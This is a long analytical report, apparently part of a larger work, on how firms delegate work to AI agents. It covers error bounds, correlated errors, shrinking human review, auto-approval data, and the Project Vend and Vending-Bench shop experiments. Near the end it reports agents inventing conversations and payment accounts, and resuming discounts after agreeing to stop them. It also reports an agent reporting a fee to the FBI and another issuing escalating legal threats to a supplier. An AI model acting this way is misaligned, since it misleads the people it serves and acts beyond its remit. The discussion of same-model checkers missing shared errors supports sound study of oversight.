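Before the agent goes live, the retailer might have clerks check 300 of its decisions. Suppose they find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. An agent that errs once in 1,000 cases would pass 74 per cent of the time, and one that errs once in 100 would pass about 5 per cent.

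By the usual convention, a trial rules out an error rate at 95 per cent confidence if that rate would produce so good a result less than 5 per cent of the time. For *n* clean cases, the highest rate still possible is therefore the one at which

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

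*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication in a procedure.

If clerks check 300 of the agent's cases and find no errors, its error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. At 3,000 requests a day, that would mean 30 errors a day, or nearly 11,000 a year. The agent may be far better than this, but the trial is too small to show it. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, the clerks would need to check 30,000 cases without finding an error. The agent would handle that many in ten days, but at three minutes a check the clerks would need 1,500 hours.

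The limit also depends on the clerks noticing every error. If they catch only 80 in 100, the limit rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent. The trial cases must also resemble the later ones, but a trial in June, for example, includes no Christmas returns.

Developers of language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a failure, even when the chance is small, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to predict failures in use. A retailer could borrow part of this method by submitting each of its 50 hardest refund requests 20 times.

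The rule of three can also make a company too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when a company combines several of these limits. If ten departments each run a clean trial of 300 cases, the limit for each agent is 1 per cent, but it is very unlikely that all ten have an error rate that high. Together, the 3,000 clean cases put the limit on their average error rate at about 0.1 per cent.

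### When one system repeats its mistakes

At six minutes a request, the retailer would need about 40 clerks to handle 3,000 requests a day. If one of them misreads the rule on opened packaging, the other 39 can still apply it correctly. An agent that misreads the rule may do so in every case where the rule applies.

Suppose each of the retailer's 3,000 daily cases has a 1 per cent chance of error, for an average of 30 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is √(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 5, and most days have between 20 and 40 errors. If all the cases fail together, there are no errors on 99 days in 100 and 3,000 on the remaining day. The average is still 30, but the standard deviation is 3,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 298.

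Real agents fall between these extremes. A smudged photograph affects one claim, while a badly worded instruction can affect hundreds. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two cases, the variance of the total is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 5 to 30, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 95.

Shared errors also undermine the rule of three, which assumes that errors are independent. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting everything wrong on a given day, a one-day trial has a 99 per cent chance of missing the problem, however many cases the clerks check. Shared errors are easier to fix once someone finds the bad instruction, though, because correcting it fixes every later case, whereas the retailer might have to retrain its clerks one by one.

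Having a second AI system check the first may not catch these mistakes, because the two can make the same errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues tested ten copies of a small model on questions with one right and one wrong answer (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, 2026). The correlation between the copies' errors, ρ, was about 0.7. *N* copies are equivalent to *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent forecasters, so the ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4.

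Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found this.

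These results concern different models, or copies of one model, answering the same question. They suggest that an AI checker will miss more of an agent's errors than the checker's accuracy implies, but they don't measure how correlated one agent's errors are across refund requests. The retailer would have to estimate that from its own records.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only about 0.3 per cent would have got none (0.75<sup>20</sup>). Some of this agreement may have been justified, because all 20 employers were filling the same job. But an employer looking only at its own shortlist would not see how many of the applicants it rejected had also been rejected by the other 19.

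### The policy inside routine work

People who do routine work often make policy without anyone calling it that. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Lipsky (1980) argued this about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion. They usually want to respond to each person individually, but they have too many cases for their resources, so they develop routines for handling people in bulk. Lipsky concluded that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

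Lipsky gives the example of welfare offices, whose practices may reduce the number of people who seek help even though staff rarely tell anyone not to apply. He argues that finding the cause requires studying what the workers do, because the cause isn't in the official rules.

A company's refund desk has less power over people's lives, but it can make policy in the same way. If Larkfield's clerks usually grant refunds a few days past the 30-day limit to customers with good records, the company's real policy is more generous than its written one, and its managers may not know this. An agent that applies the written rule strictly would end the practice without anyone having decided to do so. An agent told to "be reasonable" would decide for itself which late refunds to allow.

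*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials lost this discretion as their agencies automated. Officials who awarded student grants once estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. From the mid-1960s, computers took over more of the work. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decisions, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

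Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the prosecutor could no longer reduce it for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems. Designers had to define vague legal terms and turn them into decision trees, and each choice applied to every later case. An administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses. The change also had benefits, since decisions no longer depended on whether an official liked an applicant or had seen them arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed laws, and left open whether it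 would apply to work such as teaching or nursing.

Using a language model brings back some discretion in individual cases. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Read and Ignore* that AI agents exercise discretion themselves, without a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge. At Larkfield, the person who writes the agent's instructions decides part of the refund policy, and the agent decides the rest case by case. Changing one sentence in the instructions about customers with good records could shift the approval rate by three percentage points, but a manager may approve it as a wording change.

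### Permissions that nobody adds up

Companies also underestimate delegated tasks because different departments approve them. Suppose Larkfield's support team lets one agent pay refunds below £50, while its warehouse lets another mark returned parcels as received. Each team considers its own agent low-risk. But if the refund agent treats the warehouse entry as proof of a return, one misread label can trigger a payment that nobody has reviewed. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might interact this way, and the people who approve each agent separately may not examine any of those pairs.

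Surveys suggest that many organisations lack even a complete list of their AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and reported that 82 per cent of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. In other findings it published, only 15 per cent of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

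Responsibility for agents' access is similarly split. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 28 per cent of respondents assigned it mainly to security, 21 per cent to development or engineering, and 19 per cent to IT. In Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, most respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, and that they often receive more access than their tasks need. An agent that drafts refund replies could inherit a supervisor's right to change customer accounts without anyone intending to delegate it.

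Companies that sell security software have a commercial interest in such results. Token Security, which sells tools for finding AI agents, paid for the January survey and helped write its questions. Public auditors have less reason to exaggerate, and they have found similar gaps in government. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the US tax authority's list of its AI uses was incomplete. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that an audit in New South Wales found the same kind of problem.

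Ontario's auditor general found that government staff could open unsecured AI websites and that the responsible ministry had no controls to stop them from accidentally uploading personal information (CP24, 2026). None of these audits shows that the unlisted systems had much authority, and some may only summarise meetings.

### When delegation looks bigger than it is

An inventory of AI uses can overstate delegation as well as understate it. The US Small Business Administration listed seven uses of AI for 2025, but its officials told GAO that these were "not close to full implementation", according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Company announcements can also overstate delegation, because the announcement of a pilot may circulate for years after the company abandons it.

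Some products have less discretion than their labels suggest. An earlier GAO review of 20 federal agencies' AI inventories found that two of the inventories included systems the agencies later decided were not AI. Vendors have a reason to call ordinary software an agent, and a buyer may not be able to tell the difference from a demonstration. If the program only applies fixed rules, the buyer can check them line by line.

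Even a genuine agent may do very little without a clear task. Kozachek and Srivastava put ten models into simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing, with open-ended instructions like "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 97 per cent of runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. They tested the limits of their environment in only 0.7 per cent of turns.

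Most of these models were small or old by late 2026. Kozachek and Srivastava tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only with the instruction to look at the files and see what needed doing. It worked on a pending problem in 87 per cent of runs, and in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Inactivity is therefore a poor safeguard as models improve.

Many delegated actions are also easy to reverse. A manager can correct a roster before the shift starts, and a buyer can often cancel an order before the supplier ships it. Larkfield's refund errors cost an average of 45p a request. If Larkfield could correct half of those errors for £2 each, the average would fall to about 26p.

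Counting a system's decisions can also overstate its authority. Transport for NSW uses automated cameras to detect seatbelt offences, and IDM reports that no person sees most of the images. But at least three people review each potential offence before the agency issues a fine. If the system wrongly discards an image, a driver escapes a fine, which is a much smaller harm than fining someone who was wearing a seatbelt.

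Managers are most likely to underestimate a task when one system handles many cases and nobody complains about its mistakes, as with ranking CVs or agreeing prices with suppliers. They are more likely to overestimate a task when a person actually examines each result, or when mistakes show quickly and are easy to fix, as with draft replies and shift rosters. They can misjudge refunds in both directions, because customers complain about wrongful refusals but not about mistaken payments.

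## How do separate tasks grow into a central operating role?

Larkfield could come to depend on AI agents for most of its daily work without anyone deciding that it should. One manager approves the refund agent, another approves the reordering agent, and each considers only her own task. After two years, Larkfield may be unable to get through an ordinary day with the agents switched off. A system's operational role is the set of functions a business needs it to perform to keep working from day to day.

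Five mechanisms can enlarge this role. A clean record leads managers to raise the system's approval limits. Access granted for one task makes the next task easier to add. The system's records become the firm's working knowledge. A firm with several agents needs a way to coordinate them, and it delegates that job to AI too. Reviewers' hours stay the same as the agents make more decisions. Researchers have measured how programmers relax their approvals and how people run short of time to supervise agents, but they have much less evidence on the other mechanisms. The Larkfield figures below are illustrative.

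### A clean record raises the approval limit

Larkfield lets its refund agent pay up to £50 without approval. After the first quarter, the supervisor finds no serious error in the record, so she raises the limit to £75. After another clean quarter, she raises it to £120. Each rise seems to pass the cost test, since she has less reason to pay for checks on a more reliable agent.

But the record covers only the refunds the agent was already allowed to pay. Its accuracy on claims for £40 kettles is weak evidence of its accuracy on claims for £110 coffee machines, which may attract more fraud. Even after 300 kettle claims without an error, its error rate on such claims could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the rule of three.

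Raising the limit can also make the agent's record look better. Suppose the agent handles 200 refunds a day and makes one serious error in every 2,000. Clerks who check every refund will find such an error about once every 10 days. If a higher limit leaves them checking only 20 refunds a day, picked at random, they will find one about every 100 days. The agent is no more reliable, but the supervisor sees a tenth as many errors, which seems to strengthen the case for raising the limit again. She can avoid this mistake by dividing the errors found by the number of refunds checked, and by having clerks test a sample of larger claims before she raises the limit.

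Limits can also come down, but somebody has to notice a problem first, and fewer checks make that less likely.

### Access for one task makes the next one cheap

Suppose £15,000 of the £20,000 Larkfield spent setting up its refund agent paid for the database connection and its security, and £5,000 for the instructions and tests specific to refunds. An agent that answers delivery queries would save £9,000 a year. If Larkfield had to spend the full £20,000 to set it up, the agent would take more than two years to pay for itself, and Larkfield might not build it. With the connection already in place, the agent would cost £5,000 and pay for itself in about seven months.

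Larkfield therefore delegates tasks that would never have justified buying an agent. Whoever proposes a task has to show only that it saves more than it adds in cost, so nobody has a reason to review the access the agent already has. An agent that could at first only read orders may gain the right to change addresses, and later to send replacement parcels.

Anthropic's staff provide some evidence of tasks spreading this way. Coding-agent sessions among non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 a month in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which describes the company's report on its own workforce. One sales representative built a dashboard and a sales pipeline in three to four hours. Cheap access explains only part of the increase, because models also improved over those months and people who work for an AI company may be unusually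 willing to try its products.

The connection may not stay cheap. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian account of Anthropic's *Working with AI*, reports that much of the AI software companies had bought was out of date within months because newer models surpassed it. A company that has to replace its system each year pays some of the £15,000 again.

### The system's records become working knowledge

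When Larkfield's agent pays a claim for a cracked kettle three days after the deadline, it records why. A year later the company has thousands of these notes. A clerk with an unusual claim can ask the agent how Larkfield treated similar ones, which is quicker than finding a colleague who remembers. Her decision then becomes another note. When that colleague leaves, Larkfield may see no need to record what the colleague knew. An agent that takes over complaints to suppliers will need the same notes, so each new task makes the company more dependent on the notes.

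An agent can also turn a single answer into a rule. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that organises university seminars by emailing speakers, chasing those who don't reply and filling the dates. In the paper's worked example, a professor asks to speak by Zoom, which no existing rule covers. The agent asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed." The agent then replies to the professor and adds a general rule that speakers may use Zoom if they ask. Larkfield's supervisor could likewise change the refund policy by answering a question about one late refund, while thinking she had settled only that case.

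The organiser can read and edit these rules, unlike those an experienced administrator keeps in her head. Written rules also make it easier to train a successor. Larkfield becomes more dependent on the system only if its staff stop learning the reasons behind the rules or can no longer find them without the agent.

There is little direct evidence that companies lose knowledge this way. Employees at Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the company that they now first ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and some said they had fewer opportunities for mentoring as a result. Their impressions show a change in whom people ask, but don't show that the company knows less.

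### Several agents need a coordinator

Suppose Larkfield has 40 kettles left. Its support agent has promised replacements to 15 customers, and its website has taken 35 new orders. The stock agent forecasts the next delivery in 10 days. At first, the operations manager decides which customers have to wait.

Suppose each pair of agents conflicts once a week on average, and a manager needs 10 minutes to settle each conflict. Three agents form three pairs and take up half an hour of her week, while ten agents form 45 pairs and take up seven and a half hours. She might then let another agent settle routine conflicts and pass the rest to her. That agent now decides whether to help a customer with a broken kettle before one who has just paid for a new kettle. It also decides which conflicts are routine, and it may be the only participant that sees all the other agents' records.

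Larkfield could avoid much of this with ordinary software. A single stock record would stop two agents from promising the same kettle, and a fixed rule could put replacements ahead of new orders. The manager would then need to settle only the conflicts the rule does not cover.

Only a minority of organisations use AI agents across departments, even in a survey by a company that sells them. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 57 per cent of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16 per cent used them for processes that spanned several teams or functions. People may still direct the handovers in those processes. At Anthropic, AI assistants have taken on more of the scheduling, email and reviews of purchase requests, and Financial Express reports that administrative staff have moved towards coordination.

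### Eight quarters at Larkfield

Larkfield has two reviewers who each spend five hours a day examining the agents' decisions. At three minutes a decision, together they can review 200 a day. Over two years, Larkfield adds one group of tasks each quarter and hires no more reviewers.

| Quarter | Work added | Decisions a day | Share reviewed | Decisions nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds and simple support replies | 400 | 50% | 200 |
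| 2 | Delivery queries and address changes | 600 | 33% | 400 |
| 3 | Return labels and replacement parcels | 900 | 22% | 700 |
| 4 | Daily reorders | 1,300 | 15% | 1,100 |
| 5 | Notices about late deliveries | 1,800 | 11% | 1,600 |
| 6 | Shoppers' questions about products | 2,500 | 8% | 2,300 |
| 7 | Choice of courier, and conflicts between agents | 3,200 | 6% | 3,000 |
| 8 | Prices of slow-selling goods | 4,000 | 5% | 3,800 |

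The reviewers may not notice much change, because they examine 200 decisions a day in both the first quarter and the eighth. Larkfield's managers still have formal authority over every decision, but they have real authority over a much smaller share, because nobody on the staff has the information to overrule the other 3,800.

Exceptions further reduce the reviewers' independence as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the agents pass 5 per cent of decisions to the reviewers. In the first quarter, the reviewers receive 20 exceptions a day and have time to check 180 other decisions. By the eighth quarter, they receive 200 exceptions a day, which take up all their time. They then see only the decisions that the agents refer to them, based on the agents' limits and judgement.

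If the exceptions took no time and the reviewers chose decisions at random, they could still catch a repeated mistake. An error that affects 10 decisions a day has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in a day's 5 per cent sample (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>), and a 92 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five days. An error that happens once has a 5 per cent chance of being sampled. A small random sample is therefore much more likely to catch a badly worded instruction that causes repeated errors than a single disastrous order.

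The share of decisions reviewed can also exaggerate how much control Larkfield has lost. If reviewers examine the 200 most expensive decisions, and those account for 60 per cent of the money at stake, they still oversee most of the money. But Larkfield has to know in advance which decisions matter most, and price is only a rough guide.

Larkfield could instead keep reviewing half of all decisions. That would take 2,000 reviews a day in the eighth quarter, or 100 hours of work. At £1 a review it would cost an extra £1,800 a day, about £657,000 a year, which a competitor that skipped the reviews would not have to pay.

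By August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and 19 times as many in its research organisations, according to Financial Express's coverage of the company's workforce report. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

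It also reports that agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, describes the figure as 80 per cent of session delays, which could be much less time. On either reading, the agents often had to stop until someone answered. This is some evidence against the mechanism, because an agent that waits for an answer has not made the decision. Larkfield, too, could leave decisions waiting for review and accept slower service.

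A queue also gives a company a reason to drop the approvals that cause it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that users on several plans would no longer have to approve each action in new sessions. An automated check would review the actions instead and block those that looked destructive or irreversible. Business customers using this mode produced about 25 per cent more finished code changes, although the more productive teams may have been the first to adopt it. Users can switch back to manual approval, and the change did not affect anyone who had already chosen a different setting. But a team that had never chosen one could end up delegating more just by accepting the new default.

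### Do people hand over more as they gain experience?

The clean-record mechanism depends on people giving more freedom to systems they have seen work well. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026), the largest study of this, examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code's default at the time required users to approve each action, but they could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did it in more than 40 per cent. The rise was gradual, which is consistent with users coming to trust the agent as they used it.

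Some of the rise may have other causes. Anthropic points out that new users may have wanted a different setting all along and just taken time to change the default. People who disliked working with an agent would also have been less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change in how people supervise. New users have little need to interrupt because they approve or refuse each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

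This interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate is a poor measure of oversight, because a user who interrupts a slow agent may not have checked its work. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

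Long unsupervised runs were rare, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Because turn length did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause of the growth, and that users could already have delegated more than they did. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they had good reason to step in less often.

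People also supervised complicated work less closely. With customers' own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls (single uses of a tool) in the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent in the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Something similar happened in Larkfield's eighth quarter, when there were more decisions but reviewers had no more hours to check them.

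According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance by June 2026. The share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, so the shift towards less case-by-case approval had continued after the February study.

All the evidence on experience comes from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Programmers have better grounds for relaxing their approvals than a refund supervisor does, because they can run tests within minutes and restore an earlier version if the agent breaks something. No such test can tell a retailer whether a refund was fair, and the retailer may not get the money back if it wasn't.

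Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the tool calls by customers' agents, while customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up at most a few per cent. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates this, since around half of the calls came from outside software engineering. Counting tool calls also exaggerates programming's share, because programming agents make many calls to finish one job.

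### Does trust in one task carry over to another?

The evidence suggests that people decide how much to trust AI task by task, even within one job. A good refund agent therefore may not make Larkfield's managers more willing to let AI agree prices with suppliers.

Long and colleagues had 10 people organise a simulated seminar series with DoubleAgents on two consecutive days. On a seven-point scale, participants' reported reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8. Their comfort with letting it send emails without asking was much lower, but also rose, from about 3 to 4.3. One participant expected to intervene often at first, then let the agent do more on its own if it was consistently right.

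Participants became much more comfortable letting the agent send first invitations without approval, which follow a standard form, and slightly more comfortable with reminders and confirmations. Their comfort did not change significantly for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that these emails usually fell outside the plan and the rules, so she might want to check them. She had seen the agent do well at other emails in the series, but that had not persuaded her to trust it with these.

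The study had 10 participants, so it could easily have missed a small change. They were aged 21 to 30, used generative AI every day, and knew that the emails would go to simulated speakers. Long and colleagues also tried the system in three real events run by two organisers, who found that it saved time. But the organisers kept the right to approve every action, so those trials can't show whether they would have let it send emails without approval.

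Participants were willing to delegate more partly because the agent stopped to ask about unusual cases. One said she only skimmed the other features now that it flagged problems. In a separate test on 100 messages, the detector behind these flags was right about whether to ask 93 per cent of the time. Some of its mistakes would be needless questions, but someone who had started to skim might not notice a case it missed.

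Claude Code's users draw a similar distinction, approving single actions far more often than plans. According to Anthropic, they refuse only 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. These rates reflect more than trust, because most single actions are probably safe and a user may reject a plan just to improve it.

In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. None of these studies followed people who came to trust an agent with one kind of work, such as refunds, and were then asked to delegate another, such as hiring. They therefore support the idea that Larkfield will raise a limit on refunds more than the idea that success with refunds will lead it to delegate purchasing.

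An agent's operational role can grow even when trust in one agent does not carry over to another. Larkfield's purchasing manager may judge her agent only on its own record, but the existing connection still makes it cheaper to install. The agents still come into conflict, and the two reviewers still have only 10 hours a day. Eight managers making separate, careful decisions could leave Larkfield in the same position in the eighth quarter as general enthusiasm for AI would.

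### What 58 companies changed

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic's economists examined nearly 300 uses of AI at the 58 customers they interviewed. They scored each use on the value the business reported and how much the organisation had to change to get it. Under30CEO reports that the most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines.

Some companies made one person responsible for a whole workflow. Others moved staff to work that AI still does badly, and at some of these companies programmers began talking to customers and helping to design products, according to Qubit. One law firm paired junior staff with senior colleagues to review AI drafts. Companies that only handed out AI licences tended to get narrow uses of modest value. Similarly, executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies had not worked out what to do after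 giving staff the tools.

These results partly contradict the Larkfield example, in which a central role grows from small additions that nobody plans. In the interviews, small additions mostly stayed small, and the larger gains came where somebody had deliberately reorganised the work. But companies may have been more willing to reorganise where they already expected a large gain, so the interviews don't prove that reorganising caused the larger gains.

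According to Inc. Russia, 55 per cent of the uses increased the amount or quality of work, while 19 per cent produced no tangible benefit. In 5 per cent, checking the output took up all the time that AI had saved, and in 6 per cent, a different stage of the work held back the result. The effect of another 8 per cent was unclear. The most frequently mentioned problem was the volume of AI output that people had to check (49 mentions). Staff resistance had 43 mentions, the need for expert review and testing had 42, and regulation had only four. Larkfield's shortage of reviewers is therefore common among these companies, and it limited the benefits of AI at some of them.

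Few of the companies had dismissed anyone because of AI. Two said they had laid someone off because AI had eliminated the role, and five had pushed out staff who refused to use it. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mainly to install and support it. But about two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without it. The six startups built around AI that gave an estimate said they would need, on average, four times as many employees without it.

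Nine companies had cut contractors, including support agents and administrative workers. Qubit mentions a financial company that had let go well over 100 contractors abroad. Companies had already described this work precisely enough for an outsider to do it, which also made it easier to give to AI.

Slower hiring affects a company's ability to review AI work even when nobody loses a job. A company that doubles the work it delegates to AI without adding staff still has the same number of people who can check that work or do it by hand.

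TechRadar's *'The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks'* gives much lower figures, with 11 per cent of organisations hiring less, 6 per cent cutting contractors and 2 per cent making layoffs. Nine companies out of 58 would be about 16 per cent, so these may be percentages of AI uses rather than of companies.

The sample favours companies where AI had worked reasonably well. Anthropic chose 58 American customers for their variety, not at random, and did not include companies that had tried Claude and given it up, as TechRadar points out. The ratings of value came mostly from interviews and were not checked against company accounts.

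Even at these companies, some delegation stalled. One introduced an agent but abandoned it because staff resisted it. Another had expected AI to let it hire 90 per cent fewer people to process applications than it had planned. Inc. Russia reports that employees there kept spending more than 10 minutes checking some applications that should have taken two. It attributes this to fear of losing their jobs, though some employees may have been finding errors that the two-minute estimate did not allow for.

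## What happens when an AI system is given a whole business to run?

Larkfield's agents took on one group of tasks each quarter. A few experiments instead put an AI agent in charge of a whole small business from its first day. They test an end point that gradual delegation might reach. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, set up the best documented of these experiments, at first with Anthropic.

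### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 the two companies had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. Anthropic's *Project Vend* prints part of the instructions, which told the agent that it owned the business, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff called the agent Claudius.

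Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and requesting physical help, which Andon Labs charged for by the hour. All the emails went to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler.

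Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful items. It lost money mainly because it set bad prices. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. When tungsten cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes and a few free items. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and said it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

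It also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee it had invented, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

Anthropic blamed much of the loss on Claudius's training to be helpful, which made it too ready to agree with customers, and on its lack of good tools for tracking costs and customers. Anthropic expected better models and tools to fix most of these problems, and it tried both in the second phase.

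### Procedures and a manager

By December 2025 the business had spread to New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, describes the changes. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item in stock, look up customers and orders in a database, check suppliers' websites, and collect payment before it ordered anything. A separate agent took over branded T-shirts and other custom goods.

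Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time whenever someone asked for a new product, before quoting either. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were now realistic.

Claudius also got a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so some of the generosity had moved from discounts to forms that cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of its manager.

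The procedure probably worked better because it gave Claudius the supplier's price, and even an obliging agent is less likely to sell below a price it has just looked up. Cash added a second opinion but very little new information, because it relied on what Claudius reported. It also ran on the same model, so it had the same tendency to please. The copies of one model that Begin and colleagues tested shared most of their errors, and the same seems to have been true of these two copies of Claude, which on some nights exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

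Anthropic did not test the changes separately. The models, tools and prompts all changed within a few months, and the staff grew tired of pestering Claudius for deals. Anthropic's view that procedures helped more than the manager did is therefore a judgement rather than a measured result.

People still did a good deal of the work. Anthropic gave Claudius no means of payment so that it had to check with a person before every purchase. On the four-degree scale, Claudius set prices by itself but only drafted purchases for approval. People also delivered the goods, filled the shelves and stopped bad decisions. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum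 wage.

In June 2026 Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office business now ran so well he did not think humans could do much better. His company built the system, so the claim needs support from the business's accounts.

### The same job in a simulation

A simulation can compare models under identical conditions, which Project Vend could not. Andon Labs had built one before the office shop opened. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each model $500, a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate, and up to 2,000 messages to run it. The agent emails wholesalers, played by another language model, and tells a second agent to fill the machine and set the prices. A formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer. The score is the sum of the agent's cash, any money still in the machine, and unsold stock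 at its wholesale price.

Each model had five attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But in its worst attempt, Sonnet sold nothing and finished with $476. A business owner gets only one attempt, so the spread between attempts matters as much as the average.

Most of the breakdowns began the same way. A supplier emailed an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived and gave the order to stock the machine. The order failed because the goods weren't due until later that day. A person would check again in the afternoon. Sonnet, in its worst attempt, declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days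 to one second.

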